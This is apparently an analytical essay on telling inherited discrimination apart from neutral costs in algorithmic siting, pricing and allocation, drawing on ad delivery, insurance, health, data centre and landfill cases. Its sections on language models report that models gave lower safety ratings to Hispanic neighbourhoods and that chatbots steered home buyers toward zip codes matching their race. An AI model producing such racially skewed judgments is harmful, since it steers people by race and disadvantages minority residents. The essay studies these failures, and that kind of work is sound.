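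Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024), in *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs*, reran an optimizer for a future European electricity system covering 28 countries. They allowed costs to rise by 5%, 10% or 15%, then maximized or minimized one kind of power, such as solar, in one country or in all of them, which produced 696 plans. They scored each plan with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when shares are equal and close to 1 when one country has nearly everything.

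The fairest plans had Gini coefficients 14.4% to 27.5% lower than the cheapest plan, depending on the definition of a fair share. When fairness meant that each country produces as much electricity as it uses, the fairest plan had as much solar power as possible in Germany. When it meant that countries take on capacity in proportion to the size of their economies, the fairest plan had as much onshore wind as possible in Germany. The study examined only extreme plans, so it may have missed fairer ones. It compared countries rather than racial groups, but someone analyzing a landfill faces a similar choice between counting all the people exposed and comparing racial shares.

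Two studies of siting also found that changing the objective can reduce inequality with little loss in overall performance. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) compared supermarket locations that minimize the average distance to a shop with locations chosen by a measure that also penalizes inequality. The second set gave nearly the same average access and helped the people with the worst access more. *Lost in Siting* (2025) simulated placing home solar panels according to each of several objectives. The simulated placements added a similar amount of energy capacity to existing placement patterns, with much less inequality by race and income.

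Finding an option B that costs almost as little as A, the cheapest, undermines the claim that cost left the city no choice. If the engineers' cost estimates could each be off by 5%, they can't even be sure that A is cheaper than B. But finding B doesn't explain why A is cheapest, so proxy use, inherited cost and neutral cost all remain possible explanations. If every option within 5% of the minimum cost is in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the analyst should examine the candidate list and the zoning constraints, because changing the objective would make little difference.

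Deciding when to stop searching for a less discriminatory system is harder when the system learns from data, because someone can always train another model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) calculates which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible for a given population, and finds that classifiers with less disparity exist in most reasonable settings. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) develops a way for a company to show that it has searched enough. Both papers matter for the legal duty to consider less discriminatory alternatives.

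### Seven language models and 186 neighbourhoods

An optimizer may also take an input from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. For example, a delivery company might add a security cost to each stop based on a model's rating of the neighbourhood. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested whether such ratings follow crime or stereotypes. They had seven models rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 neighbourhoods of Chicago and 109 of Los Angeles. Each model received the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both.

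Given only coordinates, six of the seven models typically varied their ratings by only 0.01 to 0.15 points between Chicago neighbourhoods, compared with 0.20 to 1.67 points when they had the names. GPT-4o varied its ratings by 0.67 points from coordinates alone. The names were informative, since neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime generally got lower ratings. Adding the name also lowered the rating more in Chicago neighbourhoods with a higher Black share of residents and in Los Angeles neighbourhoods with a higher Hispanic share.

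Across Chicago neighbourhoods, the Black share of the population and the violent crime rate have a correlation of 0.75. A model that responded only to crime and one that responded only to race would therefore give similar ratings. After Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income, the effect of the Black share was indistinguishable from zero in six of the seven models. They found only about eight pairs of neighbourhoods with similar crime rates and very different Black shares, too few to separate the effect of race from that of crime.

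In Los Angeles, the Hispanic share and crime are less closely linked, and all seven models rated more heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods lower after the same controls. In 28 pairs with similar crime rates, the more heavily Hispanic neighbourhood scored lower on average in every model, by 0.18 points in the smallest and 2.30 in DeepSeek V4. With coordinates alone, this gap was indistinguishable from zero in six models.

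Nguyen and Lin compare two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. GPT-4o-mini rates the second 1.14 points less safe, which they attribute entirely to who lives there. That probably explains most of the gap, but they control only for crime and income, and the model might also have picked up information about street lighting or how many people are out at night. If the delivery company added $2 per stop for each point of lower safety, each delivery to the second neighbourhood would cost $2.28 more.

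Police records reflect where officers patrol as well as where crimes happen, so Nguyen and Lin separately examined homicides, which police nearly always record, and offences such as trespass, whose recorded rates depend more on patrols. Among neighbourhoods with similar homicide rates, a higher rate of patrol-dependent offences didn't consistently lower the ratings. This suggests that patrol patterns alone don't explain the models' lower ratings, though it doesn't explain why homicide rates differ between neighbourhoods.

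Hiding neighbourhood names and adding crime data both gave discouraging results. Hiding the names removed the accuracy along with the bias, since the models had learned both from the name. Nguyen and Lin then gave GPT-4o-mini each neighbourhood's name and its true position in its city's crime ranking. In Chicago, the correlation between the name's effect and the Black share weakened from −0.50 to −0.33, but in Los Angeles, the correlation with the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68.

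But they added the crime figure without removing the name, so the model could still respond to both. If the delivery company put the crime rate directly into its cost formula instead of asking a language model, the name couldn't affect the result. This would remove the stereotype and keep the crime information. It wouldn't show whether past discrimination had contributed to the crime.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models may not do better. DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, had the largest gap in the Los Angeles pairs. The models that knew Los Angeles's geography best also had the largest name effects there, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two measures. In Chicago, the link was weaker and could be chance.

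### Adding race to a regression

Regulators often can't see inside a company's pricing system, but they can collect its prices. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado proposed a test that uses two regressions. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, write them like this:

Price = μ + φW + γX

Price = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X

W is the suspected proxy, A is race, and X is the set of accepted risk factors. If adding A to the regression changes the coefficient on W, then W was picking up some of the association between race and price. Huang and Hooker flag W as a proxy if the change is statistically significant and larger than 10% of the original coefficient.

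They applied the test to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit. The suspect input was the state's figure for average claims in each zip code. None of the 34 changes was statistically significant under the usual formula, which treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices and their errors largely cancel out. All 34 changes were significant under a corrected formula, and 16 were larger than 10%.

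The corrected formula also has a problem. For a single regression, Huang and Hooker calculate the uncertainty from the part of each premium that the regression doesn't fit, but for the change between two regressions they use the whole premium. If premiums rose exactly in line with recorded claims, both regressions would give the same coefficient in every sample, so the change would have no uncertainty. Their formula would usually still give a nonzero value. I therefore consider the 34 significant results provisional. The sizes of the changes don't depend on the formula, so 16 insurers still exceed the 10% threshold.

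A change above the threshold doesn't prove proxy use, because an unrecorded cost can cause the same change. For example, an insurer serving four zip codes might charge customers exactly what their claims cost, plus $100 a year in areas with congested streets.

| Zip code | Recorded claims | Congestion charge | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Mostly white | $200 | $0 | $200 |
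| Mostly Black | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| Mostly Black | $300 | $100 | $400 |

Premiums rise by $1.50 for each extra dollar of recorded claims when the regression leaves out race, and by $1.00 when it includes race. Because the coefficient falls by a third, recorded claims count as a proxy for race under the test. The result would be the same if the insurer charged the extra $100 because customers were Black rather than because of congestion. Even if congestion is a real cost, it could be the result of past discrimination, for example if officials routed a highway through a Black neighbourhood.

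Huang and Hooker's second test compares prices directly. After they controlled for the state's claims figure and for whether a zip code was in Chicago, all 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in zip codes where most residents were not white. An insurer passes only if the data show that its gap is within a set tolerance, so it can't pass just because its sample is too small to detect a problem. The test is good evidence of a price gap but weak evidence about its cause, because it has only two controls and uses claims data from 2012 to 2014 for premiums from 2017.

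Other measures assess how well an input could act as a proxy for group membership. Sharma's test uses the range of values that reveals the most about membership, because an average over all values can hide a strong link in one range. Suppose an input is 1 for a few members of a group and 0 for everyone else. A 0 reveals little about membership, but anyone with a 1 is certainly a member, and a flexible model could use the input to treat those few people differently.

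A fixed cut-off would be harder to reach for smaller groups. Suppose an input counts as a proxy when 95% of the people in some range of its values belong to the group. The range then has to raise the odds of membership by a factor of 19 for a group that is half the population, but by about 614 for a group that is 3%. Sharma therefore applies the same factor to every group. Sharma also proposes adjusting a revealing input instead of deleting it, for example by capping a long credit history that would reveal a borrower's age. That makes sense for a prediction, but capping a land price would only make the city's cost estimate wrong.

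### When auditors have to guess race

Many audits don't know anyone's race. American lenders, for instance, generally may not collect it except for mortgages. Regulators have instead used a method that combines surnames with addresses. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and the rest are white, and a neighbourhood contains 1% of the region's Black residents but only 0.1% of its white residents. The probability that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood is Black is:

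(0.30 × 0.01) ÷ (0.30 × 0.01 + 0.70 × 0.001) = 81%

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compares the labels from a version of the method that also uses first names with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. Giving each voter the most likely label marked 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white. About a quarter of the people the method labelled Black had reported another race.

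Mixing groups in this way tends to make gaps look smaller, because each labelled group contains people from the others. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when grouped by reported race. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap by guessed race was $3.42. The errors followed the racial make-up of each zip code, which was also correlated with premiums.

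A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a city has 100 Black and 100 white residents. Seventy of the Black residents and 30 of the white residents live on the south side, and everyone else lives on the north side. The auditor labels everyone on the south side Black and everyone on the north side white.

| What the insurer does | True racial gap | Gap by guessed race |
|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone on the south side $100 more | $40 | $100 |
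| Charges every Black customer $100 more | $100 | $40 |

Guessing race from addresses exaggerates a gap that comes from location and understates one that comes from how the insurer treats individuals. An auditor could therefore mistake direct discrimination for a modest effect of location. Distinctive surnames reduce the problem, which may be why the premium gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters in North Carolina were slightly smaller when race was guessed than when it was reported. A landfill audit can mostly avoid the problem by using census counts of the people around each site.

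### Why SHAP scores don't separate the costs

Many analysts explain a model's output with SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value that scores each input by how far it moves the result from the average. For an optimizer that adds up costs, the score is the difference between an input and its average across the sites. Across sites A and B, land averages $5.0m and transport $6.25m. Site A scores −$1.0m for land and +$0.75m for transport, which add up to −$0.25m, the difference between its total and the average total.

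These scores are correct, but they would be the same whether A's land was cheap because of redlining, floods or both. Race would score zero because the optimizer doesn't use it. Even when a model does use race, a low score for it doesn't rule out unequal outcomes. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a model trained on American census records that gave race an importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction about 56% as often as another. The paper attributes this to proxies, but the score alone can't show whether the other inputs stood in for race or measured something relevant to the prediction.

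When inputs are correlated, SHAP can also divide the credit between them in a misleading way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives race and zip code as an example. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated inputs by importance can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. If two inputs are equally useful, such as a borrower's income and the ratio of debt to income, which one ranks higher can come down to chance each time the lender retrains the model. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

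Their remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 trained models and report a tie when the data can't rank one input above another. That would make an audit of the delay forecast less likely to overstate differences between inputs, but a tie between the postcode and the number of permit disputes wouldn't show whether either was a proxy for race. The land price doesn't have this instability because the optimizer adds it directly to the total.

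In SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues caution against using the scores to decide what to change in the world (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*). For example, the score for A's land price can't show what would have happened to the neighbourhood without redlining.

### Two cities with the same inputs

Suppose two cities have identical data on Sites A and B. In one, banks refused to lend near A, which lowered its land price to $4.0m. In the other, A's land costs $4.0m because it floods. Since the optimizer receives the same numbers, each rerun gives the same result in both cities, even with invented sites, new objectives or inputs removed. Reruns therefore can't show which city's price was lowered by the banks' refusal to lend. The analyst needs evidence from outside the optimizer, such as the banks' loan records, old zoning hearings,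 flood maps and sales of similar plots.

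## What have studies of real allocation and siting systems found?

Researchers can seldom rerun a real system. They can see who got a job advertisement, a delivery or a power plant, and they know how the company or city explained the outcome. With the evidence available, they could test much more of that explanation in some of the best-known cases than in others.

### Job ads that reached fewer women

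In 2019 the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published *Algorithmic Bias?*, a study of a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. The ad was meant for men and women alike, yet over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to competition from other advertisers, which makes younger women more expensive to reach.

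Suppose 1,000 views by women cost $5 and 1,000 views by men cost $4. With $1,000, an advertiser can buy 200,000 views by women or 250,000 by men. An optimizer set to get the most views for the money buys the men's views first.

This is the clearest claim of a neutral cost in the research on algorithms, because the higher price of showing ads to women is real and comes from bids by shops that have nothing to do with the jobs. But if shops bid more for women because women do more of the household's buying, and employers' long refusal to hire women helped to create that division of labour, then part of the price results from past discrimination. Lambrecht and Tucker's evidence links the price to the gap in who sees the job ads, but doesn't show why shops bid more for women.

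Price wasn't the only cause either. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, also from 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for several kinds of jobs, specifying the same audience for each. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. If the cost of reaching women had been the only cause, the cashier ads would also have reached too few women.

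Ali and colleagues also made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The audiences were still skewed, which means Facebook's system was classifying the images and predicting who would respond. They also found a price effect, since ads with smaller daily budgets reached fewer women. Lambrecht and Tucker had studied a single ad, so they couldn't have seen the effect of changing its content.

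A prediction of who will respond is an estimate, so sex or race can influence it in a way that they can't influence an invoice. The prediction may also be accurate. If men click on lumber ads more often because timber companies mostly hired men, the system would predict the clicks correctly and still pass on the effects of the old hiring.

In 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a housing case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build a system that makes the people who see a housing ad more closely match the audience the advertiser chose. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) mentions that settlement and a 2025 ruling in Washington, D.C., that let another lawsuit over algorithmic bias at Meta go ahead.

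### Chatbots that steer home seekers

Samad and colleagues, who work with the National Fair Housing Alliance, mainly studied a newer kind of system, language models. They asked seven of them where a home buyer should look in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, and each reply named five zip codes. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or gave no race. Some prompts added a preference, such as a short commute and a low budget, or a safe area for a family. Others also told the model to work out the buyer's priorities before answering.

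Steering means directing people towards or away from an area because of their race. When a home buyer stated only their race, at least one language model in nearly every city tended to recommend zip codes where more residents were of that race. More models did so when the buyer also stated a preference. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended mostly Black zip codes on the South Side to Black families. These zip codes often scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. When white or Hispanic families, or families who gave no race, made the same request, the models mostly recommended the North Side.

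In Houston, by contrast, models steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas, and adding a preference reversed the steering of Black buyers. Outside Houston, the budget and commute preference mostly produced no steering. Vaguer preferences such as "community" probably left the models more room for assumptions about what a Black or a white buyer would want.

This design changes only the buyer's race between two prompts, so any difference in the answers is a direct effect of race, not of income, budget or commute. However, Samad and colleagues calculate the link between race and recommendations separately for each group. If a model recommended the same five mostly white zip codes to everyone, its answers to white buyers would look like steering even though it treated nobody differently. The Chicago families are better evidence of steering because they received different answers.

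Companies have since replaced these models. Few buyers tell a chatbot their race, so a model is more likely to infer it from a name, an address or an earlier conversation. If newer models respond to such hints in the same way, and people follow the advice, the result will look like households' own choices in the next census.

### Same-day delivery that skipped Roxbury

In April 2016 Bloomberg mapped the areas where Amazon offered Prime members free same-day delivery. In six large American cities, Amazon had left out mostly Black zip codes to varying degrees. In Atlanta, the service covered 96% of white residents and 41% of Black residents. In Boston, it left out the mostly Black neighbourhood of Roxbury but served all the neighbourhoods around it.

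Amazon denied using race and cited the number of Prime members in an area, the distance to its warehouses and the cost of delivery. Distance can't explain Roxbury's exclusion, since vans were already driving to places around it. The number of Prime members could explain it, but outsiders couldn't check this without Amazon's figures.

Even with those figures, they couldn't have called the cause neutral. Prime costs money, so poorer neighbourhoods would have fewer members, and past discrimination helped make some of them poorer. The delivery service also makes membership more attractive. Suppose Amazon serves every area where at least 20% of households are members. One area starts at 21%, gets the service and rises to 30%, while another starts at 19% and stays there. Two years later, the gap in demand is 11 percentage points, and the delivery decision caused 9 of them.

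Within weeks, after politicians complained, Amazon said it would extend the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago. The speed of the change suggests that serving these places cost little more than leaving them out, so including them would have been a near-optimal alternative. The speed doesn't explain why Amazon originally left them out.

### A health score that predicted spending

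In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted each patient's future medical spending, on the reasoning that people who need more care cost more.

The algorithm predicted spending about equally accurately for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

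Obermeyer and colleagues had the patients' records and the algorithm's inputs, so they could train new models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted spending and 27% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. This near doubling is strong evidence that the objective caused much of the disparity.

The researchers couldn't say how much of the lower spending came from poverty, patients' difficulty in reaching a clinic, doctors' behaviour or distrust of doctors. The programme was meant to find sick people and used spending only as a stand-in for sickness, so its designers could replace that measure whatever the reason for the gap. The company that made the algorithm worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. The city choosing a landfill site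 has no such easy correction, because it has to pay for the land.

### Ranking neighbourhoods by market strength

Some American cities use an algorithm called Market Value Analysis, which sorts neighbourhoods by home prices, vacancies, foreclosures and home ownership. In a *Governing* magazine column, Le, a lawyer at the civil rights advocacy group Greenlining Institute, criticises cities for using the rankings to decide who gets public money. Detroit officials relied on them to justify cutting water and sewage services and withholding redevelopment funds in "weak markets", the city's poorest neighbourhoods and those with the largest Black shares. In Indianapolis, the recommendations put home repair, small-business support and foreclosure help out of reach of the most distressed areas.

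The cities' reason is that public money brings a larger return in stronger markets. Suppose a $20,000 grant for a new roof adds $25,000 to the value of a house in a strong market and $8,000 in a weak one. A city that wants to raise its tax base would fund the first roof, but a city that wants to keep families in dry houses has no reason to prefer it. Because the city doesn't pay the home price, officials can change the objective without knowing why the price is low, as in the health case.

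Le argues that the prices reflect redlining, which supposedly accounts for 40% of the gap in home values for Black Americans between 1950 and 1980. The figure and dates match the estimate by Aaronson and colleagues, but that estimate compares neighbourhoods graded D with those graded C, not Black owners with white owners. It also doesn't show how much redlining contributes to prices today.

The column also doesn't show what the algorithm changed. If Detroit's officials had already decided to withdraw from these neighbourhoods and used the ranking to justify that decision, they might have withdrawn without the ranking. Comparing the city's budgets from before and after it adopted the tool would help to settle this.

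California uses similar facts for the opposite purpose. Its CalEnviroScreen tool scores communities by measures such as unemployment and exposure to pollution, and the state gives the most burdened ones priority for some of its climate funds. The Greenlining Institute helped to pass the law behind this priority, so Le has an interest in praising it. Still, the effect of a neighbourhood's data depends on how they are used, since signs of distress shut a neighbourhood out of repair programmes in Indianapolis but can bring it money in California.

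### Looking for nuclear sites on old industrial land

*Multi-objective Combinatorial Methodology for Nuclear Reactor Site Assessment* (Erdem, Daley and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 265 coal plant sites and 34,211 brownfields in the United States as places to build nuclear reactors. Brownfields are previously developed plots that may be contaminated, such as old factories, rail yards and landfills. Reusing a coal plant's roads, buildings and grid connection could cut construction costs by 15% to 35%.

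Erdem and colleagues scored every candidate nuclear site on 22 objectives, including earthquake risk, electricity prices, distance to a substation and local opinion of nuclear power. One site dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With all 22 objectives, 1,294 sites were not dominated by any other, too many to be useful. Erdem and colleagues then repeated the comparison for all 4,194,303 combinations of objectives and ranked sites by how often no other site dominated them. The best sites included two brownfields, in Florida and California, and four coal plant sites.

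The researchers describe the outcome as free of bias because no analyst assigns weights to the objectives. But every objective appears in about half the combinations, so flood risk counts about as much as the price of electricity, which is also a judgement about what matters. At least five of the 22 objectives describe the whole state, so the choice of objectives favours some states before the search compares plots within them.

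The list of candidate sites is a more serious problem for anyone interested in disparities. A plot is on the list because somebody put a factory, a dump or a power station there decades ago. Where officials zoned Black districts for industry, as Chicago's did in 1923, their decisions helped determine which plots are on it. Baltimore zoned neighbourhoods by race in the 1910s, and one of the study's three example sites is there, with eight hazardous facilities within five miles.

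Some objectives would count against old industrial districts. The Baltimore site scores zero on distance from population centres because it is 3.2 miles from one and the threshold is four miles. The study also treats nearby hazardous facilities as a safety risk. Other objectives would favour these districts because they are close to substations and main roads. To make the selection more equitable, Erdem and colleagues include the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure that covers poverty and minority status among other things. The index can change the order of the sites on the list, but it can't add a plot in a suburb that never allowed industry.

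The opinion objective also needs careful interpretation. Support for a reactor in a poll is a good reason to build there, but low recorded opposition could also mean that residents have had little chance to be heard.

As in the landfill example, comparing the residents near all the candidate sites with the rest of the country would show how much of any disparity was already in the candidate list.

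### Solar and wind farms

The choice of comparison group can reverse a finding. Earlier research compared American census tracts that had solar farms with all other tracts, and found that solar farms went to places with fewer people. *Factors shaping the siting of utility-scale solar and wind projects* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead compared projects built from 2017 to 2023 with random locations where a company could realistically have built one, which excluded city centres because they have no room. It found that solar farms were more likely to be in places with more people, probably because roads, power lines and customers are close by.

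Wu and colleagues found no significant link between a place's minority share or unemployment and the location of wind or solar projects. But their models include the cost of acquiring land, so past discrimination that affected siting through land prices would not show up as an effect of race, just as it did not in the table of 200 plots.

They then used the models to predict where companies would build next, and compared tracts the federal government had designated as disadvantaged with other tracts. Solar farms were less likely in disadvantaged tracts in the Midwest, the South and the Northeast. For wind, the Midwest was the only region where all four of their models agreed. In the West, there was no significant difference for either technology.

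The two results can both be true if the disadvantaged tracts differ in things like power lines, terrain and land use, which would produce a disparity without anyone choosing sites by race. Those differences may have neutral causes, but the models can't show whether anyone once kept a power line out of a district because of who lived there.

It is unclear who loses when disadvantaged areas get a low share of solar farms. These areas keep their farmland and views but may miss the tax revenue and jobs. Wu and colleagues leave the question open because the answer depends on the project. Hardly anyone would argue that people lose out when a landfill isn't built near them, but for a solar farm, an analyst has to ask the residents before calling a low share either protection or exclusion.

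### Do data centres go to minority neighbourhoods?

Data centres have many more site requirements than landfills. Companies look first for electricity, then for fibre-optic cables, a low risk of floods and earthquakes, water, tax breaks and affordable land, according to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026). Two recent studies seem to disagree about who lives near data centres.

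*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) examined 5,105 existing and announced data centre campuses and concluded that they are not systematically in tracts that are poorer or have a larger non-white share of residents. *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* (Hampton and Nost, 2025) looked at 550 centres that environmental agencies regulate and found that people living within a mile are disproportionately people of colour compared with the national median, though usually not disproportionately poor.

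The detailed figures from Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues resolve part of the disagreement. The last column of the table gives the average for tracts without data centres.

| Tracts with data centres | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
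| Poverty share | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |

Their conclusion is right about income and poverty. On race, it doesn't hold for the centres that opened in 2023 or earlier, which were in tracts that were clearly less white than others. The difference for 2024 and 2025 could be due to chance, and only the planned campuses are in whiter places than average.

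At about 65 a month for five years, those planned campuses make up roughly three-quarters of the total, and many will never open. If all of them did, American data centres would use about 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030, while a national laboratory forecasts 325 to 580 for 2028. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues assume that the sites companies use will resemble the ones they announce. That may be wrong, since Ma reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars. If well-organized places block projects more often than others, more of the campuses that open will be in places with less power to object.

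The remaining disagreement probably arises because the two studies count different things. The 550 regulated centres are just under a tenth of the national total, and about 4 million people live within a mile of them, or roughly 7,300 per centre. At the density of the planned tracts, the same one-mile radius would hold about 3,100 people. The regulated centres are therefore in more crowded places than the planned tracts, and such places tend to be less white.

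The two studies also average differently. Suppose nine rural centres each have 100 people within a mile, 80% of them white, and one city centre has 20,000, of whom 30% are white. The average across the ten places is 75% white, but only about 32% of the 20,900 people living near a centre are white. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues average over tracts, which have broadly similar populations, so a tract with thirty campuses counts the same as a tract with one. Counting people within a mile gives crowded places more weight. It also includes neighbours across a tract boundary, and the siting research showed that looking only at host tracts can miss them.

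Results can also depend on whether a study compares neighbourhoods with the median or the mean. If five neighbourhoods are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% people of colour, the median is 30% and the mean is 42%, so a neighbourhood at 38% is above the median but below the mean. Hampton and Nost use the median, while Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber use the mean, so the same neighbourhood could count as disproportionate in one study but not the other.

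Neither study compares the data centres with other places that had enough power and fibre to host one, as Wu and colleagues did for solar farms. Neither shows whether the centres or the current residents came first. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe every tract by its 2020 population, so a campus that opened in 2011 may have done so when its tract was much whiter. The tracts with older centres were richer and less white than average, so cheap land in poor districts probably doesn't explain why companies chose them. Companies may instead have wanted the cables and customers of large metropolitan areas, which are richer and more diverse.

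Living near a data centre is also an imperfect measure of the burden. Most of a centre's pollution comes from the power plants that supply it, which may be far away, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues don't estimate who breathes it. Hampton and Nost report air pollution from all sources, including traffic, so their data can't show how much the centres added.

### The turbines at Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at a site called Colossus 2. According to Gaffney's 2026 *Scientific American* article, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the data centre is in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven and its main power site is nearby, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

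*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the turbine site are Black. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) also finds that the pollution affects Black communities most. The 94% figure excludes nearby residents of Mississippi, where the turbines are. The Black share of all residents within five miles could be much lower and still be far above the national share.

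The company brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. The NAACP, the civil rights organization that sued the company in April 2026, counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. On the lower estimate, a data centre using that much power could earn about $5 billion a year, or nearly $14 million a day.

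At that rate, land prices hardly matter. Even if past discrimination had lowered the land's price by $10 million, making up the difference would cost the company less than one day of delay. Penalties may not change the choice either. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which would be about $3.4 million a day if each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation.

Discrimination could still have contributed to what made this site fast, such as existing power lines and pipelines, or residents whose objections officials were used to ignoring. Whether it did would depend on the company's other options and how soon each could have had power. A permit exemption also made the site faster. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Mississippi's regulator told the company its turbines were exempt from air permits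 because they were mobile and temporary. An optimizer would treat such an exemption as a difference in constraints between states.

The number of temporary turbines had grown to 69 by July 2026, when the company agreed with the regulator to remove them all by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026), *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. The company estimates that removal will take a year, according to Campbell (2026), *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and rejected the argument that the turbines are exempt as mobile sources. The same court had already turned down the Justice Department's attempt to end the case.

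Permanent turbines are still on the way. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld its approval of 41 of them in November. The lawsuit is about air permits under the Clean Air Act, so the NAACP could win it without the court considering why the plant's site was chosen.

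## Does it matter morally whether a disparity was inherited?

Suppose old loan files and land sales show that redlining lowered the price of Site A by $1.0m, and that the landfill would otherwise have gone to Site B. The waste company that buys the land opened in 2015, had no part in the redlining, and pays the asking price. A critic says the company is making an old wrong worse. A defender says it has made an ordinary deal that may even help the neighbours. Someone else thinks the history is irrelevant, because the landfill would be just as bad for the people at A if their land were cheap because of floods.

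### Adding to an earlier wrong

The critic's view comes from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who writes about "compounding injustice". As Loi and colleagues summarize it, relying on evidence that reflects an earlier injustice is morally troubling because it compounds the original wrong. This holds even when the evidence is accurate. Suppose an employer illegally withheld a worker's wages, the worker fell behind on a loan, and a landlord now rejects the worker because of the missed payments. The landlord did not take the wages, but the worker has now been denied a home because of the theft.

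The waste company is in the landlord's position. Banks refused loans to families at A, which made the land cheap, and the company now puts a landfill there because of the low price. The company is responsible only for its own choice, not for what the banks did, but that choice adds a second harm to one the families should never have suffered.

This argument is most persuasive when redlining and the landfill harm the same people. Some of A's residents may be the children of families who couldn't get loans, and may have inherited less as a result. Others may have moved in last year for the low rent. The landfill harms the newcomers too, but it doesn't add to anything the banks did to them, unless the banks wronged Black residents as a group and the newcomers belong to that group. The landowner may be an investor who bought the plot cheaply in 2010 and lost nothing to redlining.

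It also matters whether the lending discrimination changed where the landfill went. It did if it lowered land prices in A by 20%, but if it lowered them by only 5%, A would have got the landfill even with fair lending. The company relied on a distorted price in both cases, but counting only the first as compounding is easier to defend. The drawback is that applying the principle then requires estimating how much the discrimination lowered the price.

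Loi and colleagues object that the principle covers too much. It condemns police cameras as well as predictions from old crime records, since both send more patrols to neighbourhoods that injustice has already harmed. Similarly, even if A's only advantage were a shorter drive for the trucks, the landfill would still add to the troubles of people the banks had mistreated. This is a defect in a test meant to sort good evidence from bad, but less of one for a city choosing a site, because people who already carry unjust burdens may have a stronger claim to be spared another, whatever made their land attractive.

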